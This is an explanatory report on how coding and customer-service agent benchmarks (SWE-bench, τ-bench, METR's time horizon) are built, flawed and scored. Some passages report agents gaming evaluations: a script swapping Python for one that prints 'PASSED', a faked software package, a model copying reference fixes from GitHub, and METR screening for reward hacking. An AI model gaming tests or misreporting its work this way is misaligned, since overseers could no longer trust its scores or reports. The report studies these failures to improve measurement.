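Aggarwal and Hu estimated the rate for the whole benchmark using two language models as judges. The judges read each issue and its tests, then decided whether a competent developer could write a reasonable fix that the tests would reject. The researchers checked the method on tasks that people had already assessed. The judges flagged 89% of the tasks known to have overspecified tests and 4% of those known to be fine. Across all of SWE-bench Verified, they flagged 23% of tasks.

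The top 30 public entries solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88% of the others. That gap alone doesn't prove the tests were unfair, since the judges might also flag hard tasks more often. So Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the tests on the flagged tasks, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed. Of these, 61% now passed, which would raise some entries' scores by as much as 12 percentage points. But when they forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches also passed. Some of the 61% are therefore probably wrong patches that passed only because the tests were weaker.

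OpenAI's other worry was contamination, the presence of benchmark tasks or their solutions in a model's training data. SWE-bench is especially vulnerable because its projects and their fixes are public. OpenAI became suspicious when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, a task from the Django project, the tests required a new parameter called `edit_only` that the issue didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the possibility that such a parameter had been added around Django 4.1. The change was apparently in the model's training data.

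To look for contamination more systematically, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per task to try different prompts and draw out details that would suggest a model had trained on it. Because GPT-5 had access to the answers, a separate model checked that its questions didn't give too much away. Each of the three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the issue for at least some tasks. Gemini, for example, produced the corrected rule for checking usernames in a Django task, along with the line numbers of the change.

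The experiment shows that all three models had been trained on some of the tasks, but not how much this raised their scores. OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had been trained on, partly because training had exposed them to the unstated requirements. The unfair tests therefore favor memorized fixes, since a model can fail with a correct fix of its own and pass with a memorized one. This also matters when deciding how much work to leave to an agent, because a company's private code usually won't have been in the training data.

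OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

### SWE-Bench Pro and its repairs

SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks from 11 projects in Python, Go and JavaScript or TypeScript, and the fixes often span several files. Each task includes a description of the problem and a list of requirements written by a person. The list also covers any new functions or other interfaces that the tests use, which should prevent failures like the one in the pylint task.

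OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after five months. In July 2026, its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that the best models' scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that about 30% of those tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of them broken, and a separate review by five engineers per task found 249.

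A model can pass 80% of the tasks even though 30% are broken, partly because some broken tasks are too easy. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix could pass. Models could also find the answers online. Dan, Da and colleagues report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) that one leading model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and that only 237 of those successes remained once the researchers blocked its access to the site. Flaws that raise a score can partly offset flaws that lower it, and the total score alone doesn't show whether this has happened.

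OpenAI attributed the unclear tasks to the use of issues and pull requests, which "were originally created for human collaboration, often through long back-and-forths". The benchmark gives the agent the opening request and grades it with the final tests, but leaves out the conversation in which people worked out what they wanted.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, criticises OpenAI for publishing its overall findings but not its verdict on each task, which prevents others from recalculating scores without the broken tasks. He wants every leaderboard to include a record of what reviewers checked and removed. He also notes that by April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were adding footnotes about possible memorisation to scores they still advertised.

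Dan and colleagues at Scale AI and Reflection AI published a repaired version in October 2026. They fixed 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. The engineers' main rule for the instructions was that if a hidden test checks behaviour that the original fix introduced, the instruction must state that behaviour, though not how to program it. A second engineer, who hadn't seen the original task or its solution, then had to write a fix that passed the tests, using only the new instruction.

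One repaired task asks the agent to list the applications installed on a Mac. If the program can't read an application's name, it must use the folder's name instead. Agents reported `Sample.app`, while the test expected `Sample`. None of the agents tested on the original version solved this task. The repaired instruction says to remove the `.app` ending, and all five systems the researchers ran on it passed. The researchers examined 27 such changes to instructions, including 18 on tasks that every earlier agent had failed. The leading systems now all solve 15 of those 18. In most of these cases, the agents had lacked information that they might have got in a real project by asking one question.

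The new version is also harder to cheat on. The original benchmark graded patches in the same container the agent had used, so a simple script could replace the Python program with one that printed "PASSED" and get full marks without touching the code. Some agents made a fake software package when they couldn't download the one they needed. The new version grades each patch in a fresh container and blocks all internet access except the connection to the model. An agent that looks up an existing fix hasn't shown that it can repair the software itself, though looking one up is often sensible in a real job.

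On the repaired tasks, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code scored 99.4%, and the weakest of the 11 systems listed scored 87.2%. The repairs make these scores a much more trustworthy measure of coding ability. They also mean that the person who wrote the instruction has decided nearly everything about what the software should do, leaving the agent to decide how to implement it.

Another successor, DeepSWE, takes the opposite approach to instructions. According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, its 113 problems come with brief prompts, and its developers took them from private code to reduce the risk of contamination. The testing firm Artificial Analysis has replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its rankings. Briefer prompts should leave the agent more to work out, although a score alone doesn't show whether the agent used good judgement or guessed correctly by luck.

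### The same model in different harnesses

The harness also affects a SWE-bench score, and its effect was very large in the early years. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller and easier selection of the tasks, GPT-4's score ranged from 2.7% with an early retrieval-based harness to 28.3% with a harness called CodeR. The retrieval-based harness searched for relevant text and put it in the model's prompt. These results are old, but they show that a developer could raise a model's score tenfold without changing the model. OpenAI concluded that a safety assessment has to allow for improvements that outsiders might make to the harness after a model's release.

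The effect was still present in 2026. In February, Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests of models, upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified. Models' scores improved significantly, according to the change log on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now omits the older results by default.

Dan and colleagues tested the effect directly by running three models in each of three harnesses on all 642 repaired tasks. One harness, mini-swe-agent, gives the model only a command line and stops any command that runs longer than 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add special tools for reading, searching and editing files.

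| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The harness changed Inkling's score by up to 7.5 points but made little difference to the two stronger models' scores. It could also affect token use, as Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-swe-agent and half that in Pi. I would be wary of concluding that harnesses no longer matter for strong models, because scores this close to 100% have little room to differ.

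None of this variation reflects a difference in autonomy. GPT-4 had no human help in either harness, so it was just as independent when it solved 2.7% of the tasks as when it solved 28.3%.

### What pass/fail grading discards

SWE-bench scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) re-scores published results from eight benchmarks to find out what information this loses.

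The top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified were only 3.6 percentage points apart in September 2026, and no two of them differed by a statistically significant amount. Errors in the tests are larger than these gaps. When Dong and colleagues applied a stricter set of tests that other researchers had written, the typical leading agent lost 17.7% of its passes, which would lower a score of 80% to about 66%. The stricter tests reduced the number of agents statistically tied for first place from 23 to five. However, they changed the order of agents with neighbouring ranks about as much as deleting the same share of passes at random.

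These errors are the opposite of those Aggarwal and Hu studied. Some tests accept wrong patches and others reject right ones, sometimes within the same benchmark. Dong and colleagues treat the stricter tests as correct, but those tests may also impose unfair requirements, so 17.7% is better read as an estimate than as a count of wrong patches.

Pass/fail grading also ignores how good a successful solution is. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to speed up a slow database query. The test measures the running time, checks whether it is below a limit, and discards the measurement. Dong and colleagues re-ran 13 tasks of this kind and kept the measurements. Three models had tied on passes, but on a financial portfolio task that all three passed every time, one model's median speedup was 10.9-fold, while the others' was 1.3-fold, about the same as the reference solution's.

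The researchers propose a graded score for such tasks:

s = G × min(3, max(0, log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)))

G is 1 if the solution is valid and 0 if it isn't. J is the measured quantity, where higher is better, J_base is a baseline, and J_ref is the result of a strong reference solution. Suppose the original program runs at speed 1 and an expert's version runs at speed 4. A valid solution that runs at speed 2 scores log 2 / log 4 = 0.5. One that matches the expert scores 1, and one that runs at speed 16 scores 2. If the pass mark were the expert's speed, the first solution would fail and the other two would pass equally. The score is capped at 3 so that one extraordinary result can't dominate the average.

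This wouldn't help much with SWE-bench, because most bug fixes have no natural quantity to measure. Dong and colleagues checked a sample of 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and found none whose tests compared a measurement with a limit. For those tasks, they recommend stricter tests and reporting cost separately. Even so, automated tests would miss qualities that matter to maintainers, such as whether they can understand the code.

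### Whether maintainers would merge the patches

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers reviewed them on GitHub, much as they would any contribution, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them.

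Maintainers don't always agree with one another, or with decisions their projects made years ago. To allow for this, METR mixed in 47 of the original human fixes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24.2 percentage points lower by the maintainers' standard than by the automated grader's. Some patches didn't fix the problem, and some fixed it but broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. GPT-5 had more trouble with code quality than the Anthropic models did.

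METR also checked whether the tests reject valid patches by having maintainers review 31 patches that had failed them. The maintainers found valid patches for only one of the 27 issues involved. This seems to conflict with Aggarwal and Hu's estimate that 23% of the benchmark's tasks have overspecified tests. Both findings could easily be true, though, because METR's sample is small and a maintainer can reject a patch for poor code even if it fixes the bug.

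The study covers only three of the benchmark's 12 projects and one harness, and its models are no longer the best available. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks, but METR asked them to ignore whether a patch included its own tests, which made the standard more lenient than usual. METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor normally revises a patch after a maintainer comments on it. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems.

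SWE-bench leaves out that round of comments, which is a form of human involvement. The agent's work ends when it submits a patch, but in most projects somebody still has to read the patch, ask for changes and decide whether to accept it. If a project had skipped that review because of these models' scores and merged every patch that passed the tests, about half of the merged patches would have been ones a maintainer would have sent back.

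## τ-bench: tool use with a simulated customer and a rulebook

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on customer service, using a simulated customer and a set of company rules. Most of the job in customer service is talking with the person who wants something done, which SWE-bench leaves out. Customers rarely explain everything in their first message, and the company has rules about what it will do for them. The team worked at Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. The name, pronounced "tau-bench", stands for tool, agent and user.

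### A database, a policy and a customer

τ-bench has two settings, an online shop and an airline. The shop's database holds 500 customers, 50 types of product and 1,000 orders, and the airline's holds 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. There are 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. The agent has some tools for looking things up, such as the contents of an order, and others for changing the database, for instance by cancelling an order or rebooking a flight.

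The agent also receives a written policy. Some rules concern what customers can have. At the airline, nobody can change the flights on a basic economy ticket. Others tell the agent how to behave. It must refuse requests that break the policy, and transfer the customer to a human if and only if the request is outside its powers. Before it changes the database, it must list the details and get an explicit "yes". The tools enforce only some of these rules. The airline's cancellation tool, for example, doesn't check whether a ticket qualifies, so the agent has to.

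A language model (GPT-4 in the original version) plays the customer. It follows an instruction, hidden from the agent, that describes who the customer is, what they want and what they would accept instead. The customer reveals the request bit by bit as the agent asks about it. One customer is instructed to mention only what the agent has asked for.

When the customer ends the conversation, a program compares the database with the state it should be in. If the customer wanted to know something, such as the size of a refund, the program also checks that the agent's messages contain the answer, and the agent has to pass both checks. The conversation can take any course, but each task must have only one correct result, so Yao and colleagues rewrote each customer's instruction until they could find no ambiguity in it. They also ran every shop task at least 40 times to look for faulty tasks.

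### An exchange that went wrong

In one shop task, with GPT-4o as the agent, a customer called Yusuf Rossi wants to exchange two items from the same order for a keyboard with clicky switches and a thermostat that works with Google Home. According to his instruction, he would accept a keyboard without a backlight and wants everything dealt with in one go.

The agent asks for an email address. The customer prefers to give a name and postcode, which the policy allows, and the agent finds the account. When it asks which items to exchange, the customer mentions only the keyboard. The agent looks up the order and the available keyboards, finds that the customer's first choice is out of stock, and offers two others. The customer picks one. The agent lists the details, says the price difference will be refunded to the customer's credit card, and asks for confirmation. The customer confirms, and the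 agent makes the exchange, with a refund of $3.17.

The customer then brings up the thermostat. The agent finds a suitable model and gets a second confirmation, but this time the tool returns an error. The shop allows only one exchange per order, and the policy requires the agent to collect all the items before starting. The first exchange changed the order's status from "delivered" to "exchange requested", which rules out another. The agent wrongly reports that the order is still marked as delivered and transfers the customer to a human. The final database shows one exchanged item instead of two, so the agent fails the task.

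The customer consented to the exchange the agent made but didn't know about the one-exchange rule, so asking for consent couldn't catch the mistake. Yao and colleagues point out that real customers don't know such rules either, and argue that the agent has to allow for this.

They also examined 36 of GPT-4o's failures in the shop. In just over half, the agent entered a wrong detail or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In a quarter, it made the wrong kind of decision, as it did here. In the rest, it completed only part of the request.

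### The chance of succeeding every time

An airline can't give each customer several attempts and keep the best one. Yao and colleagues therefore proposed a measure called pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k"), which is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If the agent succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

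Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs. Its pass^1 is the ordinary success rate, 6/8 = 0.75. For pass^4, there are C(8, 4) = 70 ways to pick four of the eight runs. Of these, C(6, 4) = 15 contain only successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or about 0.21.

Coding benchmarks often report pass@k instead, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For the same eight runs, pass@4 is 1, because any four include at least two successes. Pass@k is a sensible measure if a test can show which attempt worked.

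The average success rate doesn't show how an agent's failures are spread across tasks. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the others has a pass^1 and a pass^8 of 50%. An agent with an even chance on every task also has a pass^1 of 50%, but its pass^8 is about 0.4%. A company could give the first agent only the kinds of request it handles well, but this wouldn't work for the second, which is equally likely to fail on every task.

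GPT-4o, the best model in the original 2024 tests, completed 61.2% of the shop tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. Its pass^8 on the shop tasks was below 25%. More recent models are also inconsistent. *Divergent Paths* (2026) tested three models 50 times on each of 200 tasks from τ-bench's successor, τ²-bench. GPT-5-mini had both successes and failures on 123 of the tasks, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did on 94. These counts somewhat overstate the problem, since a single failure in 50 runs is enough for a task to be counted. None of the three models is among the strongest now available.

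### Giving the customer something to do

The simulated customers in the original τ-bench can only talk. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a phone company whose customers can also check and change the settings of a simulated phone. The customer has 30 tools for this, and the agent has 13 for the company's records. If mobile data has stopped working because the phone is in airplane mode, the agent has to work out the cause and talk the customer through the fix, because it can't change the setting itself.

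A program creates these tasks by combining faults. Each fault comes with code that causes it, the steps that fix it, and a check that the phone works again. The benchmark uses 114 of the 2,285 possible combinations. GPT-4.1 completed 34% of these tasks, compared with 74% of the shop tasks and 56% of the airline tasks.

Barres and colleagues also removed the customer and gave the agent control of the phone. GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 percentage points higher this way, and that of o4-mini, another OpenAI model, was 25 points higher. Both models are old, but the comparison is useful because it changes how much a person does while keeping the model and the faults the same. Human involvement made the task harder here, so a benchmark with no user could overestimate how well an agent would do in a job where it has to work through somebody else. Communication doesn't explain the whole gap, though,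 because the agent working alone also received a written summary of the problem and of what would count as solving it.

### Simulated customers and real people

Barres and colleagues had people read samples of the conversations and mark the simulated customers' mistakes. The customer made at least one mistake in 47% of airline conversations, 40% of shop conversations and 16% of phone conversations. Most of the mistakes did no harm, but in 13%, 12% and 6% of conversations respectively, a mistake made the task impossible. Even a perfect agent would have failed roughly one airline task in eight with that simulator. The phone customers probably made fewer mistakes because their tools left them less room to improvise.

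An agent can succeed even when the simulated customer makes mistakes. In *UserProxyBench* (2026), the customer broke its instructions in nearly a quarter of successful runs. Some of these breaches may have helped the agent, for instance if the customer gave away information too early.

A simulator can also follow its instructions without behaving like a real customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people on all 165 τ-bench tasks, using the same agent. The simulators volunteered more information at the start and pushed back less when a conversation went wrong. With such a cooperative customer, an agent has less need to ask questions and can make more mistakes without being challenged.

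Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested the shop tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated customers made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. They were worst at standing in for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. Changing the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate by up to 9 points. Equally good agents may therefore have different published scores because different models played the customer.

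### Credit for doing nothing

Some τ-bench customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, which leaves the database unchanged, but so does an agent that does nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that gave only empty replies passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%.

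This is a more serious version of OSWorld's problem with impossible tasks, because an OSWorld agent at least has to say it can't do the task. The agent that gave empty replies to the airline tasks never looked up a ticket or read a rule, and a real customer would have received no answer.

τ²-bench still has many tasks where refusing is correct. According to *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), these are where grading the outcome and grading the agent's behaviour give different results. An untouched database can't show whether the agent applied the policy or simply got stuck.

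Many of the airline tasks were also faulty in other ways. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) uses only 26 of the original 50, according to its *Benchmark* page. The other 24 had problems such as wrong passenger details in the answer key, ambiguous requests, or dates that had already passed. In some, the answer key required the agent to cancel a flight that the policy didn't allow it to cancel, so agents that followed the rules failed. HAL also withdrew the results from one of its own harnesses in December 2025 because the worked examples given to the agent included tasks from the test, according to its *TAU-bench Airline* page.

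Sierra has since repaired the airline, shop and phone tasks by correcting expected actions, removing ambiguities and tightening the grading. Its *𝜏³-Bench* announcement credits many of the corrections to an audit by Amazon and to outside contributors, including Anthropic.

### Recent scores

Scores on the original tasks are now much higher. On the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 completed 54% of the 50 airline tasks, some of which are faulty. As of August 2026, the highest shop score listed on AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail* (2026) page was 91.9%, for Claude Opus 4.6. The page collects scores from many sources, so small differences between them mean little.

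Newer versions are harder. Sierra added a banking test whose rules are spread over 698 documents, and the best model it tested, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of the tasks. Giving the model exactly the documents it needed raised its score only to 40%, so finding the right rule was just part of the difficulty. Sierra also tested agents that speak to customers by phone. With background noise, poor connections and interruptions, these agents completed 26% to 38% of tasks, compared with about 85% for the best text agents.

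*τ^τ-Bench* (2026) tests whether an agent can use a client's records and existing code to build a customer-service agent, which then serves simulated customers. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code had the best result in September 2026. The agents it built passed 23.9% of the simulated conversations, while a version built by experts passed 82.2%.

### Who decides, and what the score checks

τ-bench is closer to a real deployment than the benchmarks without a user, because a person (or a simulation of one) takes part in the work. The customer chooses the goal, supplies the preferences and approves each change. The agent plans how to carry out the request and works out which rules apply.

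However, the policy determines how independently the agent works. It requires the agent to ask before every change to the database and specifies when to hand over to a human. A high score is evidence that the agent can follow someone else's written rules about which decisions it can make itself. That is useful to a company with a detailed policy, but it doesn't show much about what the agent would do if the policy didn't mention when to ask. Agents may well ask too little then. In τ^τ-Bench, one of the agents' main failings was telling the client almost nothing, although the client knew what the product had to do. SWE-CoWork examines a similar choice with simulated colleagues.

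The score doesn't fully measure obedience either. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could process a return without asking the customer and still pass, because the database would look the same. An agent that asks for every confirmation the policy requires could therefore get the same score as one that asks for none, even though the second acts with much more autonomy.

A good score doesn't always depend on following the policy, either. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy, GPT-4o's success rate on the retail tasks fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, so common sense was enough for most of the tasks it could do. On the airline tasks, where the rules are more complicated, its success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. The airline score is therefore better evidence of rule-following, although an agent can earn part of it by doing nothing.

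### Reliability as a separate measurement

A grader has to read the conversation to catch an agent that skips a confirmation. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues used such a grader in a broader study, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and divided them into twelve measurements.

| Dimension | What it covers | How the researchers tested it |
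|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether the agent gets the same result in the same way at a similar cost | Ran each task five times |
| Robustness | Whether small changes or faults make it fail | Reworded requests, changed data formats and made tools fail |
| Predictability | Whether its confidence matches its results | Asked it after each task how likely it was to be right, from 0 to 100 |
| Safety | How often it breaks rules and how serious the results are | Had a language model read the record of each run |

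They tried to keep these measurements separate from accuracy. Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails. The agent with 6 successes in 8 runs scores (1.5 − 1)² = 0.25. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety because an average could hide a rare disaster.

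The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on GAIA and the 26 valid airline tasks. Accuracy rose steadily over that period, while reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

Princeton HAL publishes figures for 13 agents on the airline tasks. The most accurate agent succeeded 83.1% of the time and had an outcome consistency of 0.77. Another succeeded 78.5% of the time, but its consistency was only 0.50. The least accurate agent succeeded just 32.1% of the time but had a consistency of 0.69, mainly because it kept failing the same tasks.

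The share of runs without a rule violation ranged from 67% to 99%. Rabanser and colleagues found that the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Newer models broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare.

Newer models also judged their overall success rate better, but most were poor at telling which airline tasks they had failed. The usual measure is the chance that an agent reports more confidence in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The most accurate agent scored 0.68. This limits how far an agent can be trusted to decide when to ask for help.

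The claim that reliability has lagged behind accuracy depends partly on how the researchers combined their measurements. Most models already handled tool failures and changed formats almost perfectly, so that part of the score had little room to rise. The study also used only one harness per benchmark, and the safety results rely on a language model's judgement. The evidence that results are inconsistent is stronger because it comes from rerunning the same task.

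Rabanser and colleagues argue that the more autonomy an agent has, the more reliable it needs to be. A bad suggestion wastes some time when a programmer reviews an assistant's work, but every mistake takes effect when a customer-service agent issues refunds with nobody checking. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest could therefore be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working unsupervised. The study didn't vary the amount of supervision to test this, but the reasoning is sound as long as the reviewer can recognise a mistake.

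τ-bench's customers often can't. In another shop task, a customer wants to exchange a desk lamp for a dimmer one, preferably with a mains adapter. The shop has exactly that lamp in stock, but GPT-4o recommends the wrong one, and the simulated customer approves it without checking its features. Asking for permission reduced the agent's autonomy in that conversation, but it didn't make the exchange any more reliable.

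## METR's time horizon: how long a task an agent can complete

The benchmarks so far report the share of tasks an agent completes, which means little to anyone who doesn't know how hard the tasks were. METR's time horizon, like the protocol METR published in 2024, instead uses human working time, which most people understand. An agent's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing.

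*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and charted models' horizons against their release dates. The chart soon became one of the best known in AI. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

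### Timing the people, then the agents

The original suite had 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks that take people between a minute and about 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning research problems of about eight hours each. The other 66 were single steps that take a person 30 seconds or less, such as guessing which of four files contains a password. Kwa and colleagues needed these short tasks because the oldest models could not complete longer ones.

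| Example task | Human time |
|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a program that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Rewrite parts of a trading simulator to run on a graphics chip, aiming for a 30-fold speedup | 8 hours |

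To measure how long tasks take people, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do them as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The original study drew on more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher or outside expert estimates its length.

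These people are skilled but new to the project, and METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on a few of METR's own software issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If that ratio held elsewhere, a task that METR lists at five hours might take an insider between 17 minutes and an hour.

The agents then attempt the same tasks with no human help. METR's staff first choose and adjust a harness on separate practice tasks, then run the agent about six times on each real task. They look for reward hacking, where an agent gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in the test, and human reviewers rescore any affected runs. The process takes at least one to two weeks per model.

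### From success rates to a horizon

Agents tend to succeed on short tasks and fail on long ones. METR fits a curve to each agent's results to find the length at which its success rate passes 50%:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the agent's horizon, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent has a horizon of 60 minutes and b = 1. On a 60-minute task, t/h is 1, so p = 1/2, or 50%. On a 15-minute task, t/h is 0.25, so p = 1/1.25, or 80%. On a four-hour task, t/h is 4, so p = 1/5, or 20%.

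A program searches for the values of h and b that make the agent's results most likely. Some tasks closely resemble one another, such as making crosswords of different sizes, so METR gives each task in a family of n a weight of 1/√n. Otherwise an agent that was good at crosswords would get too much credit for it.

The same formula gives the horizon at any other success rate:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b)

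For the agent above, the 80% horizon is 60 × 1/4 = 15 minutes. This example is fairly realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found that real 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which corresponds to a b of about 0.86.

As on τ-bench, a 50% success rate could come from an even chance on every task or from always solving the same half. METR's results fall in between. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at a little over two hours. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

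### From minutes to days

Kwa and colleagues estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in March 2025, had a time horizon of a little under an hour, and found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, corrected some old ones and recalculated the results for 14 models. The results for five of them show how far the estimates moved.

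| Model | First estimate | Revised estimate | 95% interval of the revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |

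Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with a time horizon of about 12 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gave the confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). By February, the suite was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. Cotra wrote that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 longest software engineering tasks at least once. In May, METR warned on its results page that it considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

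METR therefore built harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) gives an update on how public models perform. Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

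That is about twice as fast as the seven-month doubling in the original paper, but the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different tasks. The change of tasks also makes Cotra's forecasts hard to score. In January she expected a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, and in March she raised this to more than 100 hours on tasks like those in the old suite. The new suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks.

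### Work without an answer key

The November update also covers work that a program can't mark. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged whether they could use them. The researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. METR still saw improvement, from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for Claude Opus 5.5. METR apparently set that bar lower than its standard for a design it would use.

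In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that, overall, models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

One likely reason for the difference is that companies train their models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and is easiest when a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a similar pattern, with faster progress concentrated in programming and mathematics. Another reason may be that an agent writing code can run it, see the error and try again, but it can't run a command to check whether its evaluation measures the right thing.

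METR has few judgment tasks, so these results can't support a trend line like the one for coding. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects such trends to remain hard to establish. The gap still matters for autonomy because an agent working without supervision has to make these judgments itself, and a long horizon on checkable tasks is weak evidence that it would make them well.

### Labour replaced, not time left alone

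An AI's time horizon is how much "serial human labor" it can replace with a 50% success rate, as Thomas Kwa, a main author on the original paper, explained in a METR note of January 2026. Readers may take a five-hour horizon to mean that an agent runs for five hours, or that it is safe to leave it alone for that long. Kwa put this misreading at the top of his list of corrections.

The calculation ignores how long the agent runs. An agent that completes a task that takes people five hours gets the same credit whether it finishes in one hour or four. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they look fewer things up and often write a program in one go. Anthropic's records of Claude Code are a different kind of evidence because they include the agent's running time.

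"Serial" means each step depends on the ones before it. METR has in mind work like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one.

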